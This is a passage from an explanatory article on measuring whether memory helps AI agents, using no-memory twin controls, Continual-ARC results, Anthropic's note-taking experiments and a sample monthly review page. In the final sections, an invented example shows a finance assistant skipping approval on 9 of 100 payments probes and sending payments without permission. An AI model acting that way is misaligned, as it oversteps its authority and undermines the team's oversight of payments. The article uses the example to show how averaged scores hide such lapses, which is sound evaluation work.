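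The comparison needs fewer requests if both copies do the same ones and users see only the assistant's results. If the assistant alone succeeds on 10 per cent of requests and the twin alone on 6 per cent, the gap is again 4 points, but about 400 requests are enough to reduce its standard deviation to 2 points. However, somebody has to grade the twin's results, because no user has reacted to them. The method also doesn't suit requests that need a conversation, because the user talks to only one of the copies.

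When the right answer isn't known at first, the team can grade every report after the same delay, such as 60 days. By then the accounts have closed and colleagues have had time to find mistakes. Without a common delay, older reports would look worse because there had been more time to find their errors. The graders shouldn't know which copy of the agent wrote each report.

Two biases remain, in opposite directions. Users may write shorthand such as "the board table", which the assistant knows but the twin has never seen. This makes experience look more valuable than it would be to a team that wrote its requests in full. But if the twin can open files that the assistant produced last month, it benefits from that work, which narrows the gap between them.

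The no-memory control is worth keeping after the assistant has proved effective, because memory can become harmful. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory then scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Without the no-memory score, a team would see that the agent did poorly but have no reason to suspect its memory.

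### Familiar work that comes back

Memory should help most with recurring jobs, such as a month-end report. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends tracking accuracy, cost and human intervention each time these jobs recur.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, built a benchmark around such returns. It uses ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. An agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, always with a new grid and sometimes after more than a hundred other puzzles. The agent pays one unit for each worked example it requests and one for each wrong answer, and a failed puzzle costs 16. Its twin attempts the same puzzles with its memory wiped before each one. After the stream, both take a test of fresh puzzles, and the benchmark calculates:

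share saved = (twin's cost − agent's cost) / twin's cost

Most agents saved little, even on familiar rules. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, saved nothing measurable in the prime-agent framework. GLM-5.3 Flash saved 25 per cent over three runs, although the paper's main table gives 12 per cent, with a margin of error that includes zero. A simple program that stored the worked examples and replayed them free of charge saved 44 per cent with the same model. The finance team could similarly check whether its assistant beats a copy that only opens last month's approved report.

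Lenton and colleagues traced GLM's poor result to retrieval. The agent had written a rule for every kind of puzzle, but the framework loaded only six memory entries each time and chose them before the agent knew which puzzle it would face. The right rule reached the agent on only 40 of 154 returns. An evaluator who looked only at the memory store would have found it complete. So when a job recurs, the team should log whether a relevant note exists and whether it reached the agent.

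Instructions also made a large difference. Telling GLM to write, test, store and reuse a program for each rule raised the saving to 74 per cent. But no memory method measurably helped with rules that were new to the agent. Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM did, saving 29 per cent on new rules and 57 per cent on familiar ones.

Part of that gain came from learning to operate the framework. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles inside the framework and 31 in a plain loop without tools. The twin is therefore an imperfect control, because the framework can handicap it and make it easier for the agent to beat. The finance team can guard against this by giving a few requests each month to the base model with only a short prompt.

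Continual-ARC also shows how comparing early and late work can mislead. Models that kept nothing between puzzles used more of their budget when a rule returned than when it first appeared, by 3 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. They had nothing to forget, so the later puzzles were probably harder. An agent whose budget use stayed level on that sequence would have learned something, even though comparing its early and late work would show no improvement.

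The small savings may not carry over to office work. Most of the runs used fairly small models on the easiest version of the benchmark. On the other hand, every puzzle came with a label identifying its rule, so the agents, unlike the finance assistant, didn't have to recognise a familiar job.

### What Anthropic found about notes

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent must decide what to save before it knows what it will need. In one experiment, detailed in Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. In about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 kept 10 files with about 43,000 characters and won four.

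Sonnet 3.7 recorded almost everything, including facts that soon went out of date, and once spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files. Fable 5 mostly saved information it couldn't get from the screen, such as strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out.

This comparison doesn't show that 10 files are better than 413, because it comes from one game per model, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. Fable 5 is also more than a year newer and might have won more badges with any notes, or with none. To measure the effect of the notes, the researchers would have to run each model without them or give each model the other's folder.

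Another Pokémon experiment comes closer to a controlled comparison. Claude had wrongly noted that a building at the entrance to a cave was on the far side of the mountain, so each time it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell from the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. The researchers then had the model check the same folder of notes against the full log of the session, a process Anthropic calls dreaming. The model corrected the note and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. This shows how much damage one false note can do, but it is a single case and doesn't show how often such a review introduces new errors.

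Dreaming can also reorganise what an agent knows. In a test with about 350,000 company documents, Claude gradually built a wiki of linked pages. As the number of sessions grew from 2 to 128, the share of grading criteria that its answers met rose from 13 to 48 per cent, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. However, Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, reports that ordinary search met 53 per cent of the criteria without a wiki. Using the two together raised the figure to 61 per cent. The test had only 25 questions, and building the wiki took a lot of computation.

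The wiki did better on questions about company mergers that needed facts from several documents. Lorica reports that the wiki met 87 per cent of the criteria on these questions, compared with 73 per cent for search. A finance team that mostly looks up single figures would probably gain less.

### When the developer replaces the model

An upgrade can change how much the same kind of memory helps an agent. Anthropic tested this with a series of database questions from the CL-Bench benchmark. Each question began a new session, and only the agent's notes carried over. The agent received the correct answer after each attempt and could then update its notes. Park gives the average scores.

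| Model | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

Moving from Opus 5 without memory to Opus 5.5 with memory raises the score by 0.274. If a team adds the memory first, the memory seems to contribute about 0.26 and the new model less than 0.02. If it upgrades the model first, the new model contributes 0.091 and the memory 0.183. Both calculations are valid, and they differ because the newer model can do some of what the older one needed notes for.

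The 4 points credited to the finance assistant's experience therefore measure its value only on the current model. If the gap narrows to 2 points after the next upgrade, the assistant may not have lost anything. The gap can also widen. The blog monkfrom.earth quotes Anthropic's claim that saved notes improved Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's.

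The log should also record changes to the instructions for using memory. Lorica reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, while stronger models often did better with broad goals. Keeping the old memory instructions after switching models may therefore limit the new model's performance.

For every upgrade, the log should record the date, the old and new versions, and any change to the prompt or tools. If the provider keeps the old model available for a few weeks, the team can run the same requests through both models, each with and without the learned state. The team also needs to know which notes were in use at the time. Anthropic's product documentation, *Using agent memory*, describes a store that keeps a permanent version of every change, so a team can recover the notes as they stood on any date.

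### Agents followed for weeks or months

When an agent is tested on logs that span many months, readers can easily assume that it was in use for that long. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system that its developers tested on 21 historical industrial cases. The logs covered nine months, but nobody had observed the system at work for that long.

*Working Through Representation* (2026) followed agents in real use. Seven experienced users worked with agents in a shared digital workspace for three months, on tasks of their own choosing, and all seven took part to the end. It is unclear whether the agents improved, because the study was qualitative and the setup changed along the way. The researchers let users connect their own agents in week 4, then gave those agents more control over the workspace between weeks 7 and 9. Any gain after that could have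 come from the new features or from the users' growing skill.

In *How we solved the agent memory problem*, Svale describes another shared workspace where agents got worse over time, an experimental system at the software company Sanity in which agents worked together in shared channels. The agents lost track of what others had said and forgot decisions from earlier in the session, so people had to keep replacing them with fresh ones. Svale blames repeated summarising, which kept a general account of the work but dropped the details agents needed to continue it. This is a developer's description and includes no success rates to show how large the decline was.

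Simulations make it easier to score an agent at regular intervals. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) has 50 workplace scenarios and measures success on each simulated day to test whether agents learn consistently from experience. Each scenario has only two to six tasks, though, so even a steady rise in success would be better evidence of early learning than of long-term improvement.

*ReLiveGym* (2026) covers a longer period, with eight tasks that replay weeks of real-world data. It examines how the choice of base model and harness affects an agent that must act at the right moments. This comparison can identify which agent performs best on a long job, but not whether any agent improved or declined, which would require testing earlier and later versions of the same agent on the same probes.

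### A record for each review

The finance team could review its assistant once a month and record the results on a single page. The page should begin with the versions of the model, harness and notes, and the number of requests each copy handled. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Assistant | Twin without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Task success: requests completed correctly | 82% | 78% |
| Human corrections: requests that a person had to correct | 9% | 14% |
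| Cost: tokens per completed request, including upkeep of notes | 31,000 | 22,000 |
| Communication: necessary questions missed | 25% | 40% |
| Communication: needless questions on complete requests | 12% | 8% |
| Teamwork: handovers that a colleague had to redo | 11% | 11% |
| Behaviour probes: payments for which it asked approval | 91 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Most rows can come from ordinary work, but the payment probes have to run in a test environment. Teams of agents that share a memory also need a check for lost information. Lorica describes a contract analysis in which several agents updated one table at the same time and kept only 41 of 57 required facts. When each contract had its own page, they kept all 57.

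Reducing the page to one number can hide both that the assistant does better work than the twin and that it has started to send payments without permission. Suppose the team averages three percentages: requests completed, requests that needed no correction, and payments for which the agent asked approval. The assistant scores (82 + 91 + 91) / 3 = 88, and the twin scores (78 + 86 + 100) / 3 = 88.

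Choosing different weights doesn't solve the problem, because whoever sets them after seeing the results can decide the outcome. Doubling the weight of completed requests puts the assistant ahead, while doubling the weight of approvals puts the twin ahead. An approval rule is also a limit, so extra correct reports don't make up for breaking it.

Results can be hard to combine into one score even when they measure the same thing. Lenton and colleagues give no overall score for Continual-ARC, although most of its results concern the cost of feedback. An agent that cuts this cost from 2 to 1 per cent of the budget halves it but saves only one percentage point, while an agent that goes from 100 to 90 per cent saves ten points but still uses nearly the whole budget.

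Because the rows are separate, the finance team can act on each one. It could keep the notes that improve the reports, consider whether the extra 9,000 tokens per request are worth paying for, and revoke the assistant's access to payments until the team finds the note that weakened the approval habit.
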